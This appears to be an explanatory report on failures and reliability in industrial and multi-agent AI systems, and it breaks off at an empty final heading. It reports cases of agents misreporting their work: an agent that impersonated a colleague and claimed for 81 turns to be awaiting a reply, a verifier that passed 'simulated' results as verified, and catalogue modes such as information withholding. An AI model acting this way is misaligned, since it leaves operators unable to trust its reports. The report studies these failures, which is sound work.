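# Reliability and Maturity of Layered and Multi-Agent AI Systems in Industry

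## Industrial agents, layers and how their failures combine

An industrial agent is software that observes part of a factory, utility, warehouse or data centre, chooses actions towards a goal, and carries them out through other software or machines. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents exchange messages or share data to complete a task. Researchers have built both for decades using fixed rules and optimisation routines. For example, an agent might represent a milling machine and bid against agents for other machines for the next job. Around 2023, developers began building agents around large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. These agents can read a maintenance log or an operator's typed request, write and run a database query, and choose their next step based on the result.

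In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 88 publications and counted a system as an agent only if the model takes part in interpreting the situation and choosing what to do. A program that reads a pump's vibration data and files a repair order would qualify, but one that only answers questions about the pump's manual would not. If the program that files repair orders is wrong, it can stop a production line. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, warn that decisions executed without verification can damage equipment and disrupt production.

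### One plant, from the sensors up

The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary of the industry standard of that name, sorts a plant's activities into five levels. In a dairy that pasteurises and bottles milk, level 0 is the physical process, milk flowing through a heat exchanger. Level 1 is the sensors and actuators, such as a thermometer in the pipe and a valve that admits steam. Level 2 is automatic control. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats one short program, reads the thermometer and adjusts the valve in well under a second. Level 3 is production management over seconds to days. It covers which batch runs on which line, when the line stops for cleaning and what the laboratory found in the last sample. Level 4 is business planning, which covers purchasing, stock and customer orders over days to months. Its software is usually called enterprise resource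 planning (ERP).

Operators watch and adjust the process on screens using SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The OPC Foundation places SCADA at level 3. *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation* (2024) draws the plant as a pyramid and gives supervision its own level between control and production planning. The equipment is the same in both schemes, but "supervisory level" can mean different things in different papers.

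Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, includes building automation and transport systems in its 2023 security guide's definition, so the term covers a data centre's cooling plant as well as the equipment in a dairy.

Agents are being introduced mostly at the upper layers. Ren and colleagues describe management agents that work on ERP data about demand and stock, manufacturing agents that connect to production-management software and sometimes to the machines, and maintenance agents that combine alarms, repair records and manuals to locate a fault. Henkel and colleagues counted 230 stated purposes in the 88 publications they reviewed. Of those purposes, 30.9% were helping a human user, 16.1% process optimisation, 15.7% monitoring and 10.0% control. Planning, scheduling and dispatching together made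 up about 16%, compared with nearly two thirds in an earlier survey of conventional agents. These counts come from research papers up to September 2025, so they show where researchers have put agents more than what plants have bought.

Some designs also place agents at lower levels. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) places "manager" agents at the planning level and "operator" agents at the control level. The operator agents call functions of a digital twin, a software model that stays in step with the equipment, while the existing controllers still run the real-time logic. Keeping those controllers is practical because slow response is one of the limitations that Henkel and colleagues met most often, and the steam valve's control loop must respond within a fraction of a second.

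### Layers and peers

Agents can stand in two relations to one another, and these tend to fail differently.

A layer is one level in a stack where each level directs, checks or feeds the next. Suppose the dairy's sales office needs strawberry milk by Friday. An orchestrator, the agent or program that divides a task and combines the results, asks one worker agent to check the stock of flavouring and another to find time on line 2. The second worker calls a tool, the tool passes a temperature setting to the PLC, and the PLC moves the valve. Each layer acts on what it receives from the layer above, and a wrong instruction can still be well formed. If the PLC receives a setting of 62 °C instead of 72 °C, it will hold 62 °C. Reports passed back up can also be wrong. If the tool returns "done" when nothing happened, every layer above plans as if the step were complete.

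Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 59 failed runs of one framework in which a manager assembles a team of specialists. In about a fifth of them, the manager had given the team a garbled or substituted task, so the agents who did the work never saw the original one. Instructions can also be lost partway through a run. Long-running agents summarise their own history to save space, and the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that a summary written to keep what the task needs can omit a safety constraint that has not come up yet.

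Peer agents coordinate without either directing the other. At one o'clock, the dairy's maintenance agent reads the schedule, sees that line 2 is free at three, and books a cleaning. At half past one, the scheduling agent moves the strawberry batch into that slot. Both agents acted sensibly on what they had read. Database engineers call the maintenance agent's problem a stale read, and they call it a lost update when one program overwrites another's change. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that agents that share changeable data recreate the same problems that database transactions were invented to prevent.

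The older rule-based agents resolved such conflicts by negotiating under a fixed protocol in which one agent announces a job, others bid, and the announcer awards it. Language-model agents seldom negotiate. Henkel and colleagues found negotiation in 3 of their 88 publications (about 3%), compared with roughly 42% in the earlier survey. Many of the systems now called "multi-agent" are probably layered systems with an orchestrator on top, though a real plant will usually contain both layered and multi-agent arrangements.

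### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as interchangeable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the standard definitions. A fault is a cause, such as a thermometer that reads four degrees high. An error is a wrong state inside the system, such as the incorrect temperature stored in the PLC. A failure is a departure from the service the system is supposed to provide to its users, such as the dairy bottling under-heated milk. A fault can lie dormant for months, and an error can disappear before anyone outside the system notices.

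In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes a sequence in which a fault becomes active and produces an error, the error propagates until it causes a failure, and that failure is a fault for whatever depends on the failed part. The sequence repeats because systems feed other systems. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this to agents and the servers that supply their tools. A server failure is an external fault for the agent. The server can fail in timing, when the answer comes late or never, or in content, when the answer arrives on time but is wrong or unusable. A simple timeout catches a late answer but not a plausible wrong number.

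Language models complicate this sequence because they can turn an error into fluent prose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 incidents in one production system. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the system expected news items. The language model downstream then wrote an industry analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models.) The paper calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". It can be harder to notice than a crash, which leaves a gap in the output.

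Wang and colleagues apply the three terms to agents, using an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. One resulting error was the agent's record that Alex Turner had received the question. The failure was that the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

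The study covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. The runs come from collections that other researchers released in 2025, and the models are well behind today's. Each run has a trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the trace contained something that contradicted the error before the failure, but an agent acted on it in only 7 of them. A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked its annotations, which is a weakness. In 59% of the runs that already had human labels, though, the model placed the fault within one step of the human label.

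One of their results comes from a plain text search and does not depend on annotators. Of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft framework, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labellers had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. Failure analysis that considers only agents as possible causes will miss faults of this kind.

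### Reliability and maturity

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *reliability* as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated interval under stated conditions. A success rate measured on a clean test set therefore describes reliability only under those test conditions. Maturity is how much evidence exists that a system works in real use. A laboratory prototype may succeed 99 times in 100 and still be immature, while a conveyor controller that has twenty years of service records but jams every week is mature and unreliable. Readiness scales grade maturity, so a high grade does not indicate how often a system fails.

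Even under fixed conditions, a single average can hide how consistently a model solves the same task. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks in simulated web services, such as renewing an expired credential or correcting a rejected request, and ran each task five times. The models solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but only between 42% and 86% all five times. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The second measure is more useful to an operator, because an agent controlling live equipment does not get five attempts at an action such as opening a valve.

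### Three grades of authority

The consequences of an agent's error depend on what the plant lets the agent do. At the lowest level, the agent only advises. For example, it reports that line 2 is due for cleaning, and a person decides whether to book it. At the next level, the agent prepares the command and executes it once a person approves. At the highest level, which engineers call closed-loop control, the agent's decisions reach the equipment without a person approving each one.

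An industrial agent's authority is distinct from its capability. Ren and colleagues rank agents by capability on five levels. At the lowest level are tool assistants, where people set the goals and make the final decisions. Higher levels range from agents that complete well-defined tasks within set boundaries to autonomy across several processes and, finally, self-evolution. Whatever an agent's capability, a plant decides how much authority to give it, and can restrict a very able agent to advice or let a weak one control a valve. The same agent may also have different authority for different actions, such as being free to reorder labels but needing a signature to change a temperature. Safety functions, such as a boiler's over-pressure trip, raise separate questions at every level of authority.

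Approval is a check that depends on what the approver looks at. In one trace that Wang and colleagues read, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. A tired operator with a long queue of requests could make the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A ten-step task with 95% reliability per step succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

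The usual remedy is a checker after each step. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, extends the formula to a checker that is itself imperfect. Let *c* be the share of errors it catches and *r* the share of those that get repaired. Let *f* be the share of correct steps that it flags by mistake, and *b* the share of those false alarms in which the "correction" damages good work. Success per step becomes

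*p′* = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

The left-hand term is the share of steps that are correct and pass the checker, and the right-hand term is the share that are wrong but that it repairs. If a checker catches and repairs 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm, *p′* is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99, and ten steps succeed about 90% of the time. The table shows how much of that gain depends on the checker's quality.

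| Checker, with *p* = 95% | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Repairs 80% of errors, no false alarms | 99% | 90% |
| Repairs 80% of errors, damages 2.5% of correct steps | 96.6% | 71% |
| Catches 20% of errors, repairs three quarters of those | 95.75% | 65% |

Real steps share a model, instructions and a history, so their errors are not independent and tend to cluster. Clustering alone helps the chain, because concentrating the errors in a few runs leaves more runs without any. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the chain's success rate is between 50%, if no two errors ever fall in the same run, and 95%, if all ten steps fail in the same runs.

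Wan and colleagues tested the independence assumption. GPT-5.5 solved single subtasks 94.9% of the time, so if failures were independent it would complete about 35% of twenty-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, excluding task families that no model could pass, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which required a chain run to pass only the final subtask and the earlier ones that later work depended on. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that succeeds in the early part of a chain tends to succeed in the rest. They did not separate the two effects, so their result is evidence against independence as a general rule but does not show how much less failures compound in real chains.

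*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite, that reliability falls faster than independence predicts as tasks get longer, and attributes this to positively correlated errors. As just explained, correlation alone cannot cause this in a chain where every step must succeed. More likely, the success rate per step falls below 95% because later steps are harder or the agent's record of the task has grown long and cluttered. *The Horizon Gap* treats independent compounding as a useful but unconfirmed baseline, and predicts that long runs will end either fine or badly derailed. This spread in outcomes may matter more to a plant than the average.

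**Successful repair.** The 80% in the example is generous. Dastidar measured a checker in his own company's product, a business-analysis agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. Of 397 spreadsheet results, 40 were wrong. The checker flagged 8 of these and the agent repaired 6, or 15% of the wrong results. The last row of the table uses these rates, although he measured them per task, not per step. When the model that had written the spreadsheet also checked it, the number of repaired results fell from 6 to 2. That comparison is based on single runs, but it is consistent with the suspicion that a checker built on the worker's own model shares its blind spots, a form of common-cause failure.

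Catching an error also does not guarantee its removal. Of the 95 failed runs studied by Wang and colleagues, 34 included some response to the error, but none of these responses fully removed the wrong state. Because the sample contains only failures, it excludes repairs that saved a run and cannot show how often repair works. A typical response changed the agent's next action but left the wrong belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so a restart would have repeated it. In a plant, restoring an agent's memory also does not undo physical effects, such as milk having left a tank.

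Dastidar's checker flagged none of 357 correct spreadsheets, which puts its false-alarm rate below about 1%. But it also missed four errors in five, and a checker adjusted to catch more would presumably flag more correct work. When 95% of steps are correct, there are nineteen correct steps for every wrong one, so even a low rate of damage to correct steps adds up quickly. At that accuracy, a checker that repairs 80% of errors but spoils more than about 4.2% of correct steps makes the chain less reliable than it would be with no checker. Even when a false alarm does no damage, somebody has to review it while the batch waits.

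## Negotiating software agents in an engine plant

In 1999, the carmaker DaimlerChrysler let software agents run a working production line at a plant in Stuttgart-Untertürkheim. The line machined cylinder heads, the castings that close off the top of an engine. The agents followed fixed rules and dealt with one another as peers, without an orchestrator, and no person approved their individual decisions. This made the project, Production 2000+, an early case of closed-loop control by a multi-agent system. Bussmann and Schild (2000) set out the agents' rules in *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* and proved some of the resulting behaviour mathematically.

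Plants normally ran such lines from a central schedule, typically covering a day, that fixed when each part would start and which machines it would visit. When a machine broke down, staff had to compute a new schedule or treat the old one as a rough guide. DaimlerChrysler's engineers instead postponed each choice of machine until the last moment. This required alternatives, so at least two machines could perform every operation. Three conveyors ran past the machines. One moved pallets forward, one moved them back and the third fed the machines, so a pallet could overtake a queue or circle until there was room.

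### How the agents shared out the work

Every workpiece, machine and conveyor switch had its own agent. They allocated work by a form of the Contract Net Protocol, the announce-bid-award scheme that Reid Smith published in 1980 as a way for computers on a network to share out tasks. A bid need not involve money. It contains whatever information the announcer asked for. In the engine plant, the workpieces announced the jobs and the machines bid for them:

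1. On entering the line or leaving a machine, the workpiece agent sent its list of remaining operations to the machines further along.
2. A machine agent bid if its machine could do the first operation on the list and had room. The bid gave the number of workpieces the machine already had on its books, and how many of the listed operations it could do in one visit.
3. The workpiece agent chose the machine with the fewest workpieces. Between equals, it chose the one offering the most operations. If no machine bid, it held another auction.
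4. Switch agents then moved the pallet towards its machine, one switch at a time. If the direct exit was blocked, the switch sent the pallet another way and raised its priority by one. Switches served the highest priority first, so that no pallet would circle forever.

The auction had a single round and no safeguards against false bids. Bussmann and Schild considered this safe because one authority designed all the agents, so a machine agent gained nothing by understating its queue. That reasoning would not apply if the agents belonged to different companies.

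### Jams, deadlocks and breakdowns

The count in each bid did more than balance the load. It covered the workpieces waiting for the machine (*P*ᵢₙ) and also those the machine had finished but that had not yet found a next machine (*P*ₒᵤₜ). A machine was ready for more work only while

*P*ᵢₙ + *P*ₒᵤₜ < *P*ₘₐₓ

where *P*ₘₐₓ was no larger than the number of pallets that fitted on its stretch of conveyor. Suppose the limit is five, and a machine has two workpieces waiting and three finished ones with nowhere to go. It stops accepting work. The machines before it then cannot pass on their own finished pieces, so their counts rise until they stop too, and eventually the loader at the start of the line feeds in fewer parts. A bottleneck anywhere therefore slowed the intake without any agent knowing the state of the whole line. A full conveyor would also have stopped the intake, but only by jamming,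 and a jam can last long after its cause has gone.

The same count also helped the system deal with breakdowns. A machine agent kept bidding during a short stoppage, because it was bidding for work that would arrive later. While the machine was down, its queue no longer shrank, so its bids became less attractive and new workpieces went elsewhere. But workpieces already bound for the broken machine would have had to wait for the repair, because under the published rules a workpiece held an auction only when it entered the line or left a machine.

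Limits of this kind can create a deadlock. Two full machines may each hold a finished workpiece that only the other can process next. Neither can accept a piece until it has released one, so both stop. This can happen only if some workpieces travel backwards, for example to repeat an operation. The engineers therefore had full machines bid as well, with a warning attached. A workpiece could accept such a bid, and enter a full machine further back, only if no machine ahead of it had bid and every bid it held carried the warning.

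Bussmann and Schild proved that this rule prevents deadlock. A deadlock needs a ring of machines, each waiting for the next. No machine ever waits for one behind it, because a workpiece going back can force its way in. Machines therefore wait only for machines further along the line, so the ring cannot close. Bussmann and Schild also proved that forced entries never push the total number of workpieces above the sum of the machines' limits, provided that work can enter each backward loop through only one machine. A forced entry just moves one workpiece from one machine's count to another's.

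The proofs did not rule out a system-level failure in which a workpiece could lose out to others indefinitely under the published rules, even though every agent behaved correctly. Bussmann and Schild acknowledged this and proposed two solutions. One gave each workpiece a budget to spend on winning a machine, which needed a central board showing all the bids. The other added a waiting queue at each machine, which kept the system decentralised.

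### Results, and why there was no second line

Bussmann and Schild simulated a line of 36 machines in four groups, using real product types, cycle times and breakdown patterns. In a typical 63-hour run, the line produced 70.54 workpieces an hour, 99.7% of the theoretical maximum of 70.73. They also simulated a mix of products made one at a time, with operations spread irregularly over the machines. They called performance in this case satisfactory but could not compute the optimum for comparison.

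DaimlerChrysler's existing lines reached at most 75% of their theoretical throughput. Comparing the agents with those lines favors the agents, because their results came from a simulation rather than a real factory and because the new line had interchangeable machines and a conveyor that let pallets overtake one another. Bussmann and Schild did not test a central scheduler on the same equipment, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from negotiation.

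The physical line began as a bypass beside an existing one. The automation company Schneider Electric built the agent software, with the switch agents running on PLCs and the others on industrial PCs. Bussmann and Schild report that performance tests agreed with the simulations, but their paper gives no throughput or failure figures for the physical line. DaimlerChrysler later moved the line, added two machines and ran it for five years, until that cylinder head went out of production. Five years of routine manufacturing is strong evidence of maturity, but weaker evidence of reliability without a record of stoppages.

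Even so, the company never built another, mostly for economic reasons. The line's special advantage was its ability to adapt to new products, but the company had to pay upfront for flexibility it might never need. A line seldom made more than two or three major variants at a time. Overhead gantries that load the machines offered similar productivity with a cheaper transport system, and nearly all of DaimlerChrysler's later lines used them.

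### Slow adoption elsewhere

Some other companies did use agents, often with less authority. At the Spanish utility Iberdrola, seven agents diagnosed faults on the electricity network and planned how to restore supply, but control engineers could change the plan or ask for another. Two of the agents diagnosed the same fault from different alarm data, so one could still give an answer if the other crashed. In *ProVis.Agent*, Jacke, Sauer and Sutschet described an agent-based system for monitoring and controlling production. They based it on the conventional software that supervised the body, paint and assembly shops at DaimlerChrysler's plant in Bremen, Germany.

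These remained exceptions. More than a decade after the Stuttgart line, *Key Contributing Factors to the Acceptance of Agents in Industrial Environments* (Karnouskos and Leitão, 2016) called progress "at best incremental". Uptake was also slow in supply chains. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021), a review of 132 papers, attributed this to immature technology, poor connections with companies' existing software and lack of trust in AI.

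The most detailed evidence on the causes is a questionnaire with 118 respondents. Leitão and Karnouskos, in *A Survey on Factors That Impact Industrial Agent Acceptance*, found that 72% of managers but only 55% of engineers and developers thought agents mature enough for production use. Among managers, 89% said that the cost of maintenance and long-term support affected acceptance, and none disagreed. Only 17% of managers were convinced that agents had already shown a real-world business benefit. For real-time control, 69% of engineers and developers expected agents to succeed, compared with 23% of researchers.

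Half the respondents worked at universities, and the survey reached them largely through conferences and mailing lists for agent specialists. It therefore provides little evidence about plant owners who had considered agents and declined. In their statistical follow-up, Karnouskos and Leitão tested eight factors, including cost, standards and hardware, and found all eight significantly linked to acceptance. The factors' weights ranged only from 0.196 for standards to 0.248 for cost, too close together to rank the obstacles. The study defined acceptance as the respondents' opinion of agents and did not measure whether anyone had bought them.

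### Obstacles that came from the technology

Some of the difficulties came from the software of the period. Engineers usually had to connect agents to physical devices case by case, which Karnouskos and Leitão describe as a huge and expensive effort in plants with tens or hundreds of devices. Standards from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents covered communication between agents but left out many industrial requirements.

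*On the Adoption of Multi-Agent Systems* (Abbas, Amin and Shaheen, 2015) describes a layer of three agents designed to sit above three old PLCs, coordinate them and check that operators' settings fell within a valid range. Before the agents could exchange anything, the designers had to define a vocabulary for them, with concepts such as "variable" and "alarm" and eight relations such as "is high". They also needed a software bridge between the agents' programming language and the controllers' communication protocol. This work was necessary even for a small system, which they tested only in simulation.

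A 2005 European roadmap noted that few commercial developers knew how to program agents. In Leitão and Karnouskos's survey, 90% of respondents with at least ten years' experience thought modern development tools would help agents spread. About 60% of experienced respondents saw a need to work with a plant's older systems, compared with 33% of students.

The engineering association IEEE (2021) addressed the connection problem in IEEE 2660.1, a recommended practice on which work had begun in 2015. It gives engineers a method for choosing how to link an agent to a low-level device such as a sensor, robot controller or PLC. Leitão, Karnouskos and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment of the IEEE Industrial Agents Recommended Practice Standard*, explain that it sorts the options by three properties:

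- **Location:** the agent runs on the device's own computer or on a remote one.
- **Interaction:** the agent calls the device directly, or the two exchange messages by publishing and subscribing to them.
- **Technology:** the link uses a particular protocol, such as OPC UA or Modbus.

Experts score each combination from 1 to 5 on response time, scalability and reusability. The user describes the application and weights the criteria, and the method discards unsuitable options and ranks the rest. Suppose link A scores 5 for response time and 2 for reusability, while link B scores 3 and 4. If response time counts for 60% and reusability for 40%, A ranks higher, with 3.8 to B's 3.4. Reversing the weights puts B ahead, 3.6 to 3.2.

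The ranking is only as reliable as the experts' scores, and the scores supplied with the standard are only indicative. The criteria also leave out the volume and frequency of data, and the standard does not directly cover synchronisation or data format. *Recommendation of best practices for industrial agent systems* (Leitão, Strasser and colleagues, 2021) illustrated the method in power systems, factories and buildings, but its use was still limited in 2023. Language models may reduce the cost of connection more than the standard has, since they can draft the linking code from a device's manual, though somebody still has to test that code on the equipment.

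### Obstacles that came from decentralised control

Agents can negotiate only if the plant offers alternatives, and Karnouskos and Leitão attribute much of the higher investment to the flexible or even redundant equipment this requires. DaimlerChrysler's second line failed because of this cost. Better software would not have removed the need for spare capacity or lowered the price of the conveyors.

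Some processes also leave little to negotiate. Abbas and colleagues point out that a factory making separate items can assign an agent to each part and machine, whereas a continuous process such as a chemical reaction requires keeping temperatures and pressures in range. The steam valve on a dairy's pasteuriser, for example, has one job, and no other machine could bid for it. Agents could still coordinate several such control loops from a higher level, as in Abbas and colleagues' design. Negotiation also takes time with any technology, even without the slow responses of language models.

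The hardest obstacle to remove is probably unpredictable overall behaviour, which Karnouskos and Leitão say made decision-makers reluctant. In a decentralised system, the behaviour of the whole line results from many local choices and is not written down anywhere. The starved workpiece shows that sensible local rules can still produce a bad result. Bussmann and Schild could rule out deadlock because their agents followed a few fixed rules. It would be much harder to prove something similar about a language model that decides afresh how to bid or whether to honour a limit.

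A plant using a language model could keep part of the guarantee by leaving the protocol in ordinary code. The deadlock proof holds whichever machine with room a workpiece goes to, so the model could choose the machine while fixed software enforced the queue limits and the forced entries. Bad choices might slow the line but could not cause a deadlock.

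## Failure records from seven agent frameworks

Researchers can prove little in advance about how language-model agents will behave, so they learn about their failures mainly by reading traces of failed runs. Much of this work starts from the catalogue of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley. The catalogue covers seven frameworks, or software kits for running teams of agents. Two of them, MetaGPT and ChatDev, imitate small software companies, with agents playing roles such as programmer and reviewer. The others are HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus.

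The agent teams failed 41% to 87% of their tasks, depending on the framework. These rates cannot be used to rank the frameworks, because the tasks also differed between them. Most tasks involved coding, mathematics, or general office and web work. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Building the catalogue

Annotators read about 150 traces without a list of categories in hand. They noted what had gone wrong in each, grouped similar notes, and continued until further traces stopped producing new kinds of failure. Three of them then labelled the same traces independently, discussing disagreements and revising the definitions between rounds. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

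κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A value of 0.88 is high, but the annotators had helped write the definitions and had already talked through their differences. Newcomers would probably agree less. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which used a different list of 12 failure modes, two experienced annotators reached 0.66.

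Reading traces by hand is slow, so Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some worked examples and had it label the rest. The model matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. High agreement is easy to reach here because most modes are absent from most traces. These figures imply that people marked any given mode in about 16% of cases, so an annotator that always answered "absent" would have scored about 84%.

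The data set released with *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* contains more than 1,600 annotated traces, nearly all of them labelled this way. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) points out that two annotators can disagree about which runs contain a failure and still reach similar overall rates, so the data set's totals may still be more reliable than its individual labels.

### The fourteen modes

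The table gives the shares from the October 2025 version of the study. They add up to 100%, so they are shares of all recorded failures, and a single run can have several. All the dairy examples are invented.

| Failure mode | Share | Invented example from a dairy |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **44%** | |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | The order is for one-litre bottles, and the agents schedule half-litre ones. |
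| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | The agent that checks stock starts rewriting the schedule. |
| Step repetition | 15.7% | An agent that already has the stock figure requests it nine more times. |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | An agent books line 1, having forgotten that it found line 1 broken. |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | The schedule is complete, but the agents go on rearranging it. |
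| **Misalignment between agents** | **32%** | |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | The agents restart their planning and lose the agreed delivery date. |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The order says "the usual amount", and an agent guesses 2,000 litres. |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | Asked why a pump is hot, the agents end up tidying the parts list. |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | The laboratory agent knows that tank 4 failed a test but reports only that it is full. |
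| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The laboratory agent reports the failed test, and the scheduler uses tank 4 anyway. |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% | An agent concludes that pump A is faulty and books a repair of pump B. |
| **Checking of results** | **24%** | |
| Premature termination | 6.2% | The agents declare the plan finished before finding time for cleaning. |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | The checker confirms that a cleaning record exists but does not read it. |
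| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The checker reads 62 °C and confirms that it meets the 72 °C minimum. |

An earlier version of the study, based on just over 200 traces, gave different figures that still circulate. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes them as roughly 42%, 37% and 21% for the three groups.

The real traces contain failures much like the invented ones. A user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", and got one that required pairs of board coordinates. In AppWorld, a supervising agent repeatedly tried to log in with the wrong kind of username. The phone agent had information about which kind the service required but did not pass it on.

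Only two failure modes, information withholding and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent by definition, and together they make up under 3% of the recorded failures. Even in the "misalignment between agents" group, the largest mode is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its own actions. The catalogue is therefore mostly evidence about how language-model agents fail whether or not they work together.

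The low share may also reflect how the frameworks work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the teams in the Berkeley data shared an orchestrator and a workspace, which left the agents little information to withhold. It examines agents that hold private data and act for different owners, and finds failures that match none of the 14 modes, such as an agent never discovering that another agent could do the job. Agents from a dairy and its packaging supplier would be closer to this arrangement.

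### Attempts at repair

Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev without changing the underlying model. The original team of agents succeeded on 8 of 32 small programming projects (25.0%). Rewriting the role instructions so that agents kept to their own jobs and respected the chain of command raised this to 11 (34.4%). Adding a check against the user's overall objective, and letting work go back for revision until a senior agent accepted it, raised it to 13 (40.6%). The results of the two fixes differ by only two projects. On a set of short coding exercises where the original team already scored 89.6%, the same fixes gained 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points.

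They also tried to improve an AG2 team that solved school mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a verification section raised the score from 84.75% to 89.75%, while reorganising the team into a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it to only 85.5%. With the newer GPT-4o, each change raised the score by between four and five points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reasonably treats these changes as plausible repairs for those frameworks, not as fixes that would work in others.

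Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, are more optimistic about structural changes. They mention improvements of up to 53% from adding an agent that summarises progress for the others, or a fixed program that decides when to stop, but give no task or baseline. They also attribute the earlier gain of 15.6 points to better prompts, although it came from the version of ChatDev with the extra check and the revision loop.

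Retrying a failed step takes less effort than any of this, but it helps only with some faults. *OrchestraBench* (2026) injected five kinds of failure into a chain of arithmetic steps performed by Claude models. The agents recovered from every tool fault. They never recovered when the task record contained misleading material or when an agent acted too early, whether the model was Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The injected fault was still present on each retry, so the agent repeated the mistake. A plant that handles errors by repeating the request would have the same problem with a wrong entry in a batch record.

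### Design or model?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from the system's design, not only from weak models. The shares in the table cannot establish this, because the "system design" category groups failures by symptom, not by cause. An agent might repeat a step because nobody gave it a stopping rule or because the model is poor at following one. A better test is to change either the design or the model while keeping the other fixed.

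The ChatDev repairs are a test of the first kind, and they show that design contributed. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which Magentic-One, one of the seven Berkeley frameworks, attempted 50 software repair tasks three times each. It solved 18% with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash and 62% with Gemini 3.1 Pro set to reason for longer. When the cheaper model stayed in charge but received advice from the stronger one, the success rate was 28% with advice at random moments. It rose to 48% when a small learned controller chose the moments, with only slightly more consultations per task. Better timing therefore added 20 percentage points, compared with 44 for replacing the model.

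Other results suggest more strongly that failures come from the model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested six models in three frameworks and found that each model's mix of failures was nearly the same across frameworks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* covers 6,028 failed runs by three leading models. Wrong facts and faulty algorithms were among the most common problems, both in each model's own surrounding software and in a shared alternative. However, the runs came from hard tasks that these models had failed, where one would expect to find a lack of ability.

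A poor design can also make a capable model fail. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) compares simple rules for how a model must format its work with two stricter, more elaborate sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed once under the simple rules, and ten and eight times under the stricter sets, each time because it violated the formatting rules. Greater ability can even make a bad instruction more harmful. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told one agent to trust another unconditionally. GPT-5 then scored 6.3% for robustness, while the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, apparently because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more faithfully.

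The evidence therefore supports a modest form of the Berkeley argument, that the same model can do considerably better in a better-designed system. It does not support the stronger claim that design matters more than the model. The modest form is the useful one for a plant, which usually buys its model and can change only the system around it.

### What persists in newer models

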